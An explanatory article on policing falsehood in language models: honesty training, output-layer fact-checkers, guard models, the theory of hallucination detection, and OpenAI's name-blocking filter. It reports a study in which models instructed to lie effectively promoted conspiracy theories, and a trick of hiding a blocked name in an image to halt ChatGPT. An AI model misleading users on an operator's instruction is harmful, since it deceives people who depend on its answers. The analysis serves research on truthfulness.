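# Can falsehood be policed at the output layer, or only through honesty training?

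## What does it mean to police falsehood in a language model?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its answers are fluent and often right, but some are false. Developers can train the model to make fewer false statements, or they can add a second program that inspects each answer before the user sees it.

That second program, a checker, labels the claims in an answer as supported or not. It works at the output layer, the stage between the model's finished text and the user, where software can block, rewrite or flag an answer. The other approach, honesty training, rewards a model for making accurate statements, matching its confidence to its accuracy and admitting ignorance.

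Suppose a man on housing benefit asks a chatbot when the new income limit comes into force. The chatbot answers "1 April", but the real date is 1 July, and he plans his working hours around the wrong date.

### One wrong date, four causes

The model may have picked up the date from a newspaper that misprinted it, which would be an honest error. The answer already matches the information the model has, so correcting it requires a better source rather than training the model to be more candid.

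Or the model may have had no information about the date. Rule changes often start on 1 April, so a program that continues text in the likeliest way will produce that date, in the same tone as a date it has good grounds for. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a guess. Asked for the closest supermarket, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, placed it on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That might be true for some Americans, but it was false for Evans and his colleagues, who were in Oxford. If the model had no information about the date, the man needed it to hedge or to abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know".

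The wrong date could also be a lie. Perhaps the company running the chatbot profits when claimants miss the deadline, and has told the model to mislead them. Models can mislead people effectively. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. When allowed to lie, the models substantially raised belief as well as lowering it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. A better source would not stop a model from lying on instruction, but a different instruction can help. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting the theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

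Finally, 1 April may once have been correct. The ministry may have announced that date and postponed the change only after the developer had collected the training text. Only a more recent source helps when a statement is out of date. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) describe this problem with one of their own quiz questions, which asked which country has the most forest per head. The correct answer changed from Suriname to Guyana soon after they had finished collecting responses.

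A checker receives the same output, "1 April", in all four cases. If it can compare that date with the ministry's current page, it can catch the error whatever the cause, but if it has last year's page, it may miss the error every time. Whoever trains the model needs to know the cause, because a remedy for guessing will not fix a misprint.

### The vocabulary

"Truthful" and "honest" are near-synonyms in everyday speech, and the whole subject depends on keeping them apart. Evans and colleagues define them, with a third term to link them, as implications that hold for every statement S:

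- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. The chatbot with the misprinted date is honest but deluded. A system that never states anything counts as truthful and honest, whatever it believes, so a truthfulness score means little without a count of the questions the system left unanswered.

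Whether a language model has beliefs is unsettled. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to a system the beliefs that best predict its behaviour where it is competent and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. Nobody can yet do this reliably for an arbitrary model, which is one reason they prefer to require truthfulness rather than honesty. Another reason is a loophole they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards a convenient falsehood and penalises only dishonesty, a model that comes to believe the falsehood gets the reward without the penalty.

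A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. A model could answer "1 April" with 30% confidence, be wrong, and still be perfectly calibrated.

A claim is supported when a given piece of evidence backs it. A supported claim can still be false. The newspaper with the misprint fully supports "1 April", even though the date is wrong. The distinction matters for checkers because they compare text with evidence and have no other access to the world.

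A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The word has stuck, though many people dislike it. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, class it with "confabulation" and "bullshit" as a mental metaphor, a term for human minds applied to machines.

### Why not leave it to the reader?

The man asked about the date because he did not know it. He could easily look it up with a search engine, but if people reliably did that, neither checkers nor honesty training would matter much.

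Yazan and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a button beside it that opened a Google search. For each person, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memory.

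Participants kept relying on wrong answers even when they could search the web. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person. Some checked everything, including correct answers, while others never saw the need. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more than with the neutral one's. Using ordinary web search did not predict better accuracy, though consulting another AI source did. The finding about web search is less surprising given that the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict and, for each wrong answer, had chosen the most common misleading one from the search results. A ministry's website would be more useful to our claimant, if he opened it.

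*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a warning would help users judge a chatbot's false answers. The 477 participants thought they were testing a health assistant. It gave them false information, some of it absurd, such as that ginger can beat chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, and a small icon warning of possible errors was not enough to change that. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, and some of them may have been sceptical already, since checking was voluntary. Just over half of those who had the option did not check.

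Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian press report published by PCWPlus in July 2026, describes five experiments that Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People with faulty AI advice answered correctly a third as often as people with no advice, and felt more than twice as confident.

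All these experiments presented errors far more often than a good chatbot does, so they show what tends to happen when an error appears, but not how many people a chatbot misleads in an ordinary week. Yazan and colleagues also cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, which is too much to check by hand.

### How false text gets made, and where to step in

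Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of human writing and repeatedly predicts the next word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more likely. The resulting model imitates human writing very well, but according to Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.

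A language model trained to imitate human text produces many true statements, because much of what people write is true, but it also repeats popular errors. When Evans and colleagues were writing, GPT-3 would answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They argued that making such a model bigger would not fix this, since a better imitator reproduces human misconceptions more faithfully. They called the argument speculative, and it applies only to pretraining. They also noted that imitation trains a model to say "I don't know" in the wrong places, because people write it about things people don't know, which are different from the things the model lacks information about.

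In post-training, the next stage, the model produces a text, a person or another program scores it, and the algorithm shifts the model towards texts that score higher. If users reward a definite "1 April" and mark down "the ministry has not confirmed a date", the model will drift towards definite dates, even if no one intends it to. Evans and colleagues describe an owner who only wants clicks and a system with a poor grasp of truth, which together produce effective falsehoods. Vidotto (2026) makes much the same argument in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* about why readers feel deceived by systems that have no intention to deceive.

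So there are three places to step in:

- **Training.** A developer can favour textbooks over rumour in the pretraining text, or pay careful evaluators to penalise falsehoods in post-training. How to set those rewards is a subject of its own.
- **Evidence before the answer.** Software can search for relevant documents and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval. With the ministry's latest notice in front of it, the model has much less need to guess.
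- **The output layer.** A checker compares the finished answer with evidence and acts on what it finds.

When a model uses retrieval, its accuracy depends largely on its sources, as Evans and colleagues point out, but good sources are not always enough. Yazan and colleagues asked chatbots with web search which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but the web contained many similar investments, some from the right year by the wrong kind of company and others by the right kind of company in the wrong year. The chatbots got the question wrong more often than right.

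Where to police falsehood also depends on who is choosing. A benefits office that rents a model from a developer will rarely have a say in its pretraining, but it can supply documents and add a checker.

### *Truthful AI* and the question of who decides

*Truthful AI*, written mostly by researchers at the University of Oxford, gave the fullest early treatment of the idea of holding AI to an explicit standard of truth. Evans and colleagues worried that one system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people, and that the law on lying relies on an intention to deceive, which may be impossible to find in a machine. They wanted a rule that did not depend on intentions.

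They proposed forbidding negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, made when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would first judge how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation, including facts that emerged after the statement was made. They would then judge what a system of the day could have worked out from the information it had, or that its owner should have given it.

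Evaluators can make that second judgment by testing other chatbots built for the same job in the same position. If nearly all of them answer "1 July" or "I don't know", then "1 April" was negligent. This fails where no similar systems exist, or where all of them have the same incentive to mislead. Evaluators could instead train benchmark systems to give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and count a statement as negligent if the evaluators' own score and the benchmark's score both fell below a threshold. Both methods ignore how capable the offending chatbot is, because companies would otherwise gain by deploying weak ones.

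This rule sorts the four causes differently. The lie and the guess are equally negligent if the right date was easy to find. The misprint is excusable if there was good reason to trust the newspaper. The verdict on the expired date depends on whether the operator should have supplied the ministry's newer notice.

Evans and colleagues expected that evaluation could be used to certify a system before release, settle complaints about particular statements afterwards, and supply a target for training. They also sketched tiers of scrutiny, with cheap software for any mildly suspicious statement and a full investigation for the hardest disputes. The cheap software resembles what is now called a checker, but a checker at the output layer acts before the user has read anything.

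The scheme needs evaluators who understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging, which Evans and colleagues recognised as a weakness. When evaluators cannot verify a claim, they must either penalise it, and discard what the system got right, or accept it, and leave the system free to lie. In 2021 a group of human experts could still outdo AI on almost all questions. Evans and colleagues expected that to end if AI kept improving, and hoped that AI systems would by then help with the judging.

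It also matters who appoints the evaluators. Evans and colleagues compare a central body that rules on true speech to the "Ministry of Truth" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and they describe how it could go wrong without a conspiracy. A government picks sympathetic judges, who make some slanted rulings. Later rulings follow the earlier ones, perhaps through AI systems that the same body has already certified as truthful, so an error made in the first year could last for decades.

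Their safeguards are sensible but incomplete. They propose that rulings rest on evidence rather than precedent, and that an AI system be free to state nearly any view if it adds suitable caveats. They also suggest having several evaluating bodies, so that no single actor controls what counts as true, but concede that this gives people more chances to capture one. The risk of capture hardly matters for the date of a benefit change, because the ministry's own notice settles it. It matters more for one of their own examples, the effect of minimum wages on employment, because no such notice can settle that question.

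## Can a false statement be filtered the way a toxic one is?

Chatbot companies already filter output for toxicity, meaning hateful, threatening or abusive language. A small program scores each text, and software blocks any that score above a threshold. These filters are fast and cheap to run, and they don't need to look up facts, as a filter for falsehood often would.

Some researchers have treated falsehood as a form of toxicity or assessed it alongside toxicity. A test prompt in *Beyond Refusal* (2026) has a model look for misinformation in an answer and give it a "toxicity value" from 1 (slightly sensitive) to 3 (very sensitive). The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes false claims under "implicit toxicity" when they serve to marginalise or harm a group. *FFT* (2023), a test of whether models are harmless, puts factuality beside fairness and toxicity, though it does define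 a factual error as a conflict with real-world facts.

The objection is that treating falsehood like toxicity is a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing truth is. A toxicity filter correctly scores both "this drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is not safe in pregnancy" near zero, since both are civil. At most one of them is true, but no threshold on that score will separate them.

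More training examples do not obviously help. Suppose the filter scores a sentence using only its text. Whether the sentence is true also depends on the state of the world. The filter would give the same score in a world where the drug harms the fetus and in one where it does not, so it would be wrong in one of them. It can avoid this only if it learned facts about the drug during training, and it would still lack any facts that were missing from its training data or discovered later.

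### Falsehoods that show in the text

The argument is too broad as it stands, because some falsehoods can be detected from the text alone. "17 × 24 = 418" is false whatever the facts about the world, and a calculator will find the error. If an answer describes a trial of 200 women, with 120 on the drug and the other 90 on a placebo, the numbers cannot all be right. A checker can detect the inconsistency but cannot determine from the text which number to correct, and the same is true of any answer that contradicts itself.

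Well-known hoaxes are another exception. A filter can match new text against a list of them, much as it does with slurs. The matching is harder, since "the moon landings were faked" and "the moon landings were not faked" differ by one word, and an article debunking a hoax has to repeat it. But it is possible, because someone has already checked the evidence and recorded the verdict. For the same reason, the list doesn't help with a claim that a chatbot has just made up.

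Lists also go out of date. The benefit claimant's "1 April" became false on the day the ministry postponed the change, though the wording stayed the same. Words also become slurs or stop being slurs, but this usually takes years, so the people who maintain a filter have time to notice.

### Context and agreement

Toxicity also depends on more than which words appear. The policy given to the judge model in *Jagged Judges* states that academic discussion, quotation for analysis and genuine questions about sensitive topics are not inherently toxic. A competent toxicity filter therefore has to recognize how words are being used. If it can do that, it can presumably also recognize when the person calling the drug safe is a character in a novel, or when the sentence begins with "suppose".

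This reply narrows the gap but does not close it, because a truth checker has to do all of that and then also find out the facts about the drug. Even the first step is hard enough that lawyers disagree about it. In *Walters v OpenAI*, Mark Walters sued over a false statement ChatGPT produced about him. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that the Georgia court concluded that a reasonable user in the circumstances could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. Tedone expects that assumption to become harder to sustain as people rely on AI for everyday and professional decisions.

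The same problem arises in European data protection law. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen argue that whether a made-up statement about a real person counts as personal data depends on if it appears factual or fictional. On that view, the same sentence could break the law in a biography but not in a short story.

People disagree about toxicity as well as truth, and *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) points out that definitions of both harm and truth can be socially dependent. But a developer can ask a panel to settle an argument about toxicity. If nearly everyone on a well-chosen panel finds a joke degrading, it is hard to see what further fact could show that they are mistaken. By contrast, a later trial can show that a drug is unsafe even if a panel of doctors unanimously called it safe.

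The doctors' agreement is still good evidence, often the best available, and developers do train truth checkers on human labels. But while toxicity labels are more or less what the developer wants to predict, truth labels are measurements of it, and all the labelers can make the same error.

### The price of a wrong block

When a toxicity filter wrongly blocks a sentence, a more careful wording will often get through, and the reader loses little. Rewording will not help if a truth filter wrongly blocks "this drug is not safe in pregnancy", because the filter targets the claim itself, so the reader loses the warning.

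The risk is greatest for claims that nobody has confirmed yet. *Beyond Harm* (2023), a study of the ethics of moderating social media, cites Twitter's promise to ban potentially harmful content that "promotes unverified claims and misinformation about coronavirus". But early in an epidemic, many true claims are unverified too.

*Beyond Harm* draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that silencing an opinion deprives people of the truth if the opinion is right, and of a more vivid understanding of the truth if it is wrong. The paper separates strong moderation, such as removing posts or pushing them far down the rankings, from milder measures such as warning labels and fact-checks. A checker at the output layer can likewise delete a claim or flag it. Flagging a true claim does much less harm than deleting it, but flags are also easy to ignore, as Liao and Sundar found with their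 warning icon.

### True sentences, false impression

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the drug by saying that a trial of 400 pregnant women found no serious side effects, that many doctors prescribe it, and that it has been on sale for ten years. All of that could be true even if a larger study, which the answer leaves out, found heart defects in newborns.

A checker that takes claims one at a time will pass an answer that misleads only by leaving out a relevant study. To catch the omission, it would have to compare the answer with what the answer should have mentioned, and that information isn't in the answer. Toxicity filters face a milder version of this problem, since a passage can demean people without containing a single offensive sentence. But in that case all the evidence is in the passage, so a filter that reads the whole passage has what it needs.

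### What guard models check

Many developers now filter with guard models, which are language models trained to sort prompts and answers into hazard categories. Several of these models have a category for falsehood or something close to it.

*BingoGuard* (2025) has a misinformation category, graded in four levels. A text that defines a conspiracy theory or reports on one belongs at level 1. Detailed instructions for spreading misinformation belong at level 3, and text that endorses conspiracies or science denial at level 4. The grades depend on the writer's attitude and the likely harm, and a grader could assign most of them without checking whether anything in the text is true. A polite but wrong answer of "1 April" does not register on the scale. The CIA did secretly dose people with LSD, but an article arguing that it did might well score high as support for a conspiracy.

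Meta's Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, comes closer to addressing truth. Besides hate and violent crime, its hazard categories include defamation, which covers verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation, and factually incorrect information about how, when or where to vote. Applying these two definitions requires facts from outside the conversation, but the model reads only the conversation. It has to rely on what it learned in training, which would not include a change of polling station made last week.

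IBM's Granite Guardian, also from 2024, judges hate, violence and profanity from the text alone. To judge what IBM calls groundedness, it also takes in the documents that the chatbot retrieved and assesses whether they back the answer. This is a much better design, and it more or less supports the category-error argument, since the evidence has to come in as a separate input. But groundedness only means that the documents back the answer, so an answer copied from the newspaper with the misprinted date would still pass.

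A harm score can still help in dealing with falsehood. *Misinformation as a harm* proposes that fact-checkers, who face far more claims than they can examine, use one to start with the claims that would do the most damage. That seems the right use for it, since a claim like "This drug is safe in pregnancy" should be checked early whether or not it turns out to be true.

### What a detector can learn from true statements alone

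A developer might hope to train a detector on so many true statements that it recognises false ones as odd, without checking them against evidence. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether this could work for a detector with unlimited computing power.

A language here means the set of statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and can check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate. One candidate, K, describes the real world, but the detector does not know which one. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. The detector can also test whether the language model would produce a given statement. The model hallucinates if G, the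 set of all statements it would produce, contains anything outside K.

After each new true statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate this with numbers in place of statements. Language Lᵢ contains the multiples of i, and the real language is L₂, the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, since they are all even, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, since some of them, such as 3, 9 and 15, are odd.

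Their first theorem ties detection to an older problem. A detector can succeed for every language on the list exactly when a learner, given the same stream of truths, could eventually identify which language is the real one. The proof runs in both directions:

- **From identification to detection.** Once the learner has settled on K, the detector works through the possible statements, looking for one that the model would produce and K does not contain.
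- **From detection to identification.** The learner treats each candidate language as if it were a language model and runs the detector on it. If a candidate lacks a truth that has already arrived, the learner strikes it off. If a candidate contains K and more besides, the detector will eventually report that it hallucinates. In the long run the first candidate to survive both tests is the real one.

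This is a problem for the developer, because identification is possible for few lists of languages. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is possible exactly when every language on the list has a finite sample of members that does not fit inside any smaller language on the list, where "smaller" means wholly contained in the first.

The multiples do meet it, although Karbasi and colleagues write that no detector exists for them. A learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen so far. If 12, 8 and 10 arrive, its guess goes from 12 to 4 to 2, and no further even number will change it. The error does not affect the theorem, whose proof does not rely on the example, but another collection shows the difficulty better.

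Suppose one language contains only the number 1, the next contains 1 and 2, the next 1, 2 and 3, and so on without end, and one more language contains every whole number. A model that produces every whole number hallucinates if the true language is any of these except the last. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 again and again. The true language could be the one that contains only 1, so the detector must eventually declare that the model hallucinates. If it never did, the adversary would keep showing 1 and the detector would be wrong forever. Once it does, the adversary shows 2 repeatedly until the detector makes the same declaration, then moves on to 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the true language is the one that contains them all. The model therefore never hallucinated, and the detector was wrong infinitely often.

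The trouble is that a detector shown only truths cannot tell a falsehood from a truth that has not arrived yet.

In the second theorem, the stream contains every possible statement, each marked true or false, and this labelling makes detection possible for any list of languages. The detector only has to test whether the model would produce each statement marked false. Every falsehood eventually appears in the stream, so the detector will find any that the model would produce.

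Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, in which people mark wrong answers as wrong. The support is weaker than it sounds, because the detector in the proof identifies a statement as false only after someone has labelled it false. In that respect it is the same as the hoax list, except that it is infinitely long.

The phrase "in the limit" also leaves out most of what an engineer would ask about. The theorem guarantees that the detector will eventually be right and stay right, but it doesn't bound how long that takes or provide a way to tell when it has happened. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs, how much computing it takes and what happens when some labels are wrong. The detector also judges the model as a whole, while the benefit claimant wants to know about one date. A single falsehood among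 billions of possible outputs is enough for the verdict "hallucinates", which we already know applies to real chatbots. Karbasi and colleagues suggest it would be more useful to ask whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

The negative theorem can also be avoided, at least in theory, if every candidate language contains exactly one statement from each pair of a claim and its negation, such as "this drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is not safe in pregnancy". Each true statement would then show that its negation is false, so true statements could take the place of labels. Real text does not meet this condition, because people seldom write denials of things that nobody has alleged. For example, before ChatGPT invented the story, no newspaper had reason to report that Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Trondheim had not murdered his sons.

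### Blocking the name

Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But according to a complaint by noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, the answer got his home town and number of sons right, and the ages it gave were about as far apart as his children's real ages.

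A toxicity filter would probably not flag this answer, since it reads like a sober news summary. A claim-by-claim checker with good sources might confirm the town but find nothing about a conviction. That protects Holmen only if the operator has set the checker to block claims for which it finds no evidence.

By then, OpenAI had adopted a cruder method for some other people. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user, and listed five more names that triggered it: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that typing any of the names it tested anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced the reply "I'm unable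 to produce a response". The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, so the block was part of the ChatGPT product and the underlying model could still write about these people.

The first person OpenAI filtered out of ChatGPT's answers was probably Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct. ChatGPT had falsely said he was jailed for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, an American law professor, was filtered too, though he had not threatened to sue. ChatGPT had accused him of sexually harassing a student on a trip to Alaska while he was teaching at a university. The trip never took place, he has never taught at that university, and the *Washington Post* article ChatGPT cited does not exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), Turley complains that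 OpenAI solved the problem "not by erasing the error but erasing the individuals in question".

The filter blocks every statement that names Turley, true or false. Averaged over the two groups, true statements and false ones, it makes the right decision half the time, which is no better than chance. It works like the most primitive kind of toxicity filter, except that it blocks a person's name instead of a slur.

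The filter also affects other people with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks for help with a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake, and lifted the block. The filter also created a new weakness. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website could in principle use the same trick to stop ChatGPT from reading its pages.

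OpenAI never published its reasons for choosing these names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* presents the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. That explanation fits Hood, but Turley had not threatened OpenAI, and Walters, who had sued, was not blocked when Ars Technica tried his name. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, still got no answer about Turley. It is unclear whether the filter was still in place in 2026.

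### Hiding a falsehood and correcting it

OpenAI had itself said that blocking a false statement about a person can block true ones too. noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's wrong date of birth. The complaint did not name him, but noyb's Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that it was him. Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block it on prompts such as his name only by blocking everything else about him too.

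The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify errors. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), which announced the Holmen case, noyb argues that a block does not satisfy this requirement, because the law covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until its results about Holmen are accurate. It also suggested a fine.

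Deleting something from a trained model is hard. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the energy cost of retraining at up to several million dollars, and describes quicker methods of "machine unlearning" as largely unexplored and far from ready for use. There may also be nothing to delete, because a hallucination is newly generated text, as Meyerdierks and Jansen stress, and not a copy of a faulty record. The false claim that Holmen had been convicted of murder was presumably never stored as a fact, and the model put it together when he asked.

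In practice, web search solved the visible problem. ChatGPT began to search the web when people asked it about a person, and noyb accepts that the chatbot has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. This helps both users and Holmen without hiding anything true, but it does not settle noyb's legal argument, which is about what remains inside the model.

Blocking a name also makes more sense for some people than for others. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about Holmen, a private citizen in Trondheim, so blocking his name would withhold very little from the public and spare him a terrible accusation. Blocking Turley or Schrems would withhold more, because they are public figures and there is plenty of true information about them that people have reason to look up. ChatGPT could have stopped giving a wrong birthday for Schrems without blocking his name. noyb objected that ChatGPT kept giving wrong dates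 when it could have told users that it did not have the information.

Both complaints were still pending in late 2026, according to noyb. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Schrems case moved from Austria to a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025. The Irish commission had taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025.

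## How does a fact-checker placed after the model work?

OpenAI's name filter only had to match a string of letters. A fact-checker has to work out what an answer claims and compare each claim with evidence. Suppose the man on housing benefit receives this answer:

> The weekly income limit for housing benefit is rising to €400. It takes effect on 1 April and applies to single people and couples. That will be a relief for many families.

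The ministry's current notice reads "From 1 July, single claimants may earn up to €400 a week" and does not mention couples.

### Finding the claims

Some systems first decide whether to check an answer at all. *Token-Level Truth*, a blog post from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes a small classifier that reads the user's question. The system skips the check if the user wants a poem, an opinion or help with code. Classifying the question takes about 12 milliseconds. Because the classifier reads only the question, a wrong date in a poem about the new limit would go unchecked.

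The checker next drops sentences that contain nothing to verify, such as the third one here. People don't always agree on which sentences those are. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three annotators marked which sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers contained factual claims. Their agreement was only 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.72 after they had practised and discussed their differences.

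A language model then splits the remaining sentences into separate claims:

1. The weekly income limit for housing benefit is rising to €400.
2. It takes effect on 1 April.
3. It applies to single people.
4. It applies to couples.

Splitting a passage into separate claims helps because a checker that judges the whole passage at once tends to miss one wrong detail among several right ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) found this with summaries of news articles. But there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into two claims, and those into smaller ones such as "California exists".

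The splitter can also correct the text without anyone noticing. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes splitters that replace a claim in the text with a version recalled from training. A splitter whose training data included the right date might write claim 2 as "1 July". The checker would then approve a claim that wasn't in the answer, and the man would still read "1 April". Nobody has measured how often this happens in deployed checkers. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) instruct their splitter to copy claims word for word to guard against this.

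Copying also has a drawback, because a sentence like "It takes effect on 1 April" means little until "It" is replaced with "the new income limit for housing benefit". If too much context is missing, the checker may look up the wrong thing. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the sentence is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", it might look false because he opposes regulation of AI. In another of their examples, "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about the architect of an immigration policy, and a page about a man who designs buildings seems to confirm it.

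Their own tool, Claimify, discards a sentence if it cannot tell which of two meanings the writer intended. That prevents a wrong verdict, but the reader still sees the unchecked sentence. Adding context freely risks introducing claims that the text does not support. In a comparison in *TriQua* (2026), the tool whose claims made the most sense on their own also produced more claims that did not follow from the original text. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by checking simple sentences whole and breaking up only the complicated ones.

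### From evidence to verdict

If the chatbot retrieved the ministry's notice before answering, the checker can use the same notice. Otherwise, the checker has to search. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what goes wrong when a checker searches for evidence on medical answers. Some retrieved passages were irrelevant, or concerned the general population when the claim was about pregnant women. Others came from weak studies, or mentioned the topic but contained no claim about it.

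More evidence does not necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of search results from ten to twenty, the share of unsupported sentences their checker caught fell from 16% to 11%, probably because the extra results were mostly noise. A second search aimed at the doubtful parts of a sentence raised the share to 52%.

Many checkers also cut long documents into pieces. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) cut every 320 tokens (words or parts of words), and acknowledge that their system cannot detect an inconsistency that spans a cut. Oukelmoun and colleagues divide each document five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, and compare every claim with all 31 pieces.

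Each comparison uses a small model trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A claim's score is the highest probability of implication from any piece of the evidence, minus the highest probability of contradiction from any piece. With the ministry's notice as evidence, claims 1 and 3 might score 0.93 and 0.90. Claim 2 might score −0.91, because the notice gives a different date. Claim 4 might score 0.02, because the notice neither supports nor contradicts it.

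Judging a claim can be difficult even with the right passage at hand. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, but the evidence gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. They also found that some judges overlooked the relevant passage, relied on information that was not in the evidence, or reached a verdict that didn't match their own reasoning. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *EAVer* that language models without special training lean heavily towards "supported".

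When several passages bear on one claim, the checker has to combine them. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) takes five passages, weights each by its relevance, and separately adds up the probabilities of support (S) and contradiction (C). The share of support is then S / (S + C). The formula leaves out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant passages cannot outweigh one that supports the claim. But it can also turn very weak evidence into a verdict. If the five passages barely address the claim, S might be 0.06 and C 0.02, which gives a 75% share of support, enough to pass a threshold of 70%.

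The verdicts on the claims also have to become a verdict on the answer. A simple average would report that the notice supports two claims out of four, which does not tell the man that the date is one of the other two. Oukelmoun and colleagues flag the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less, so the wrong date is enough. If every score is positive, they multiply the n scores together, take the nth root and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the chatbot had given the right date and claim 2 had scored 0.92. The result would be

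1 − (0.93 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.02)^(1/4) ≈ 0.65,

which is above their threshold of 0.5, so the unsupported claim about couples would still trigger a flag. Subtracting the ordinary average from 1 would give 0.31, and the answer would pass.

### Acting on the verdict

vLLM's software lets the operator block a suspect answer, add a warning to it, record the problem in a log, or attach the warning as a header, a line of data that accompanies the answer. A header goes to the application that called the model, so the man sees a warning only if the application's developer has arranged to show one.

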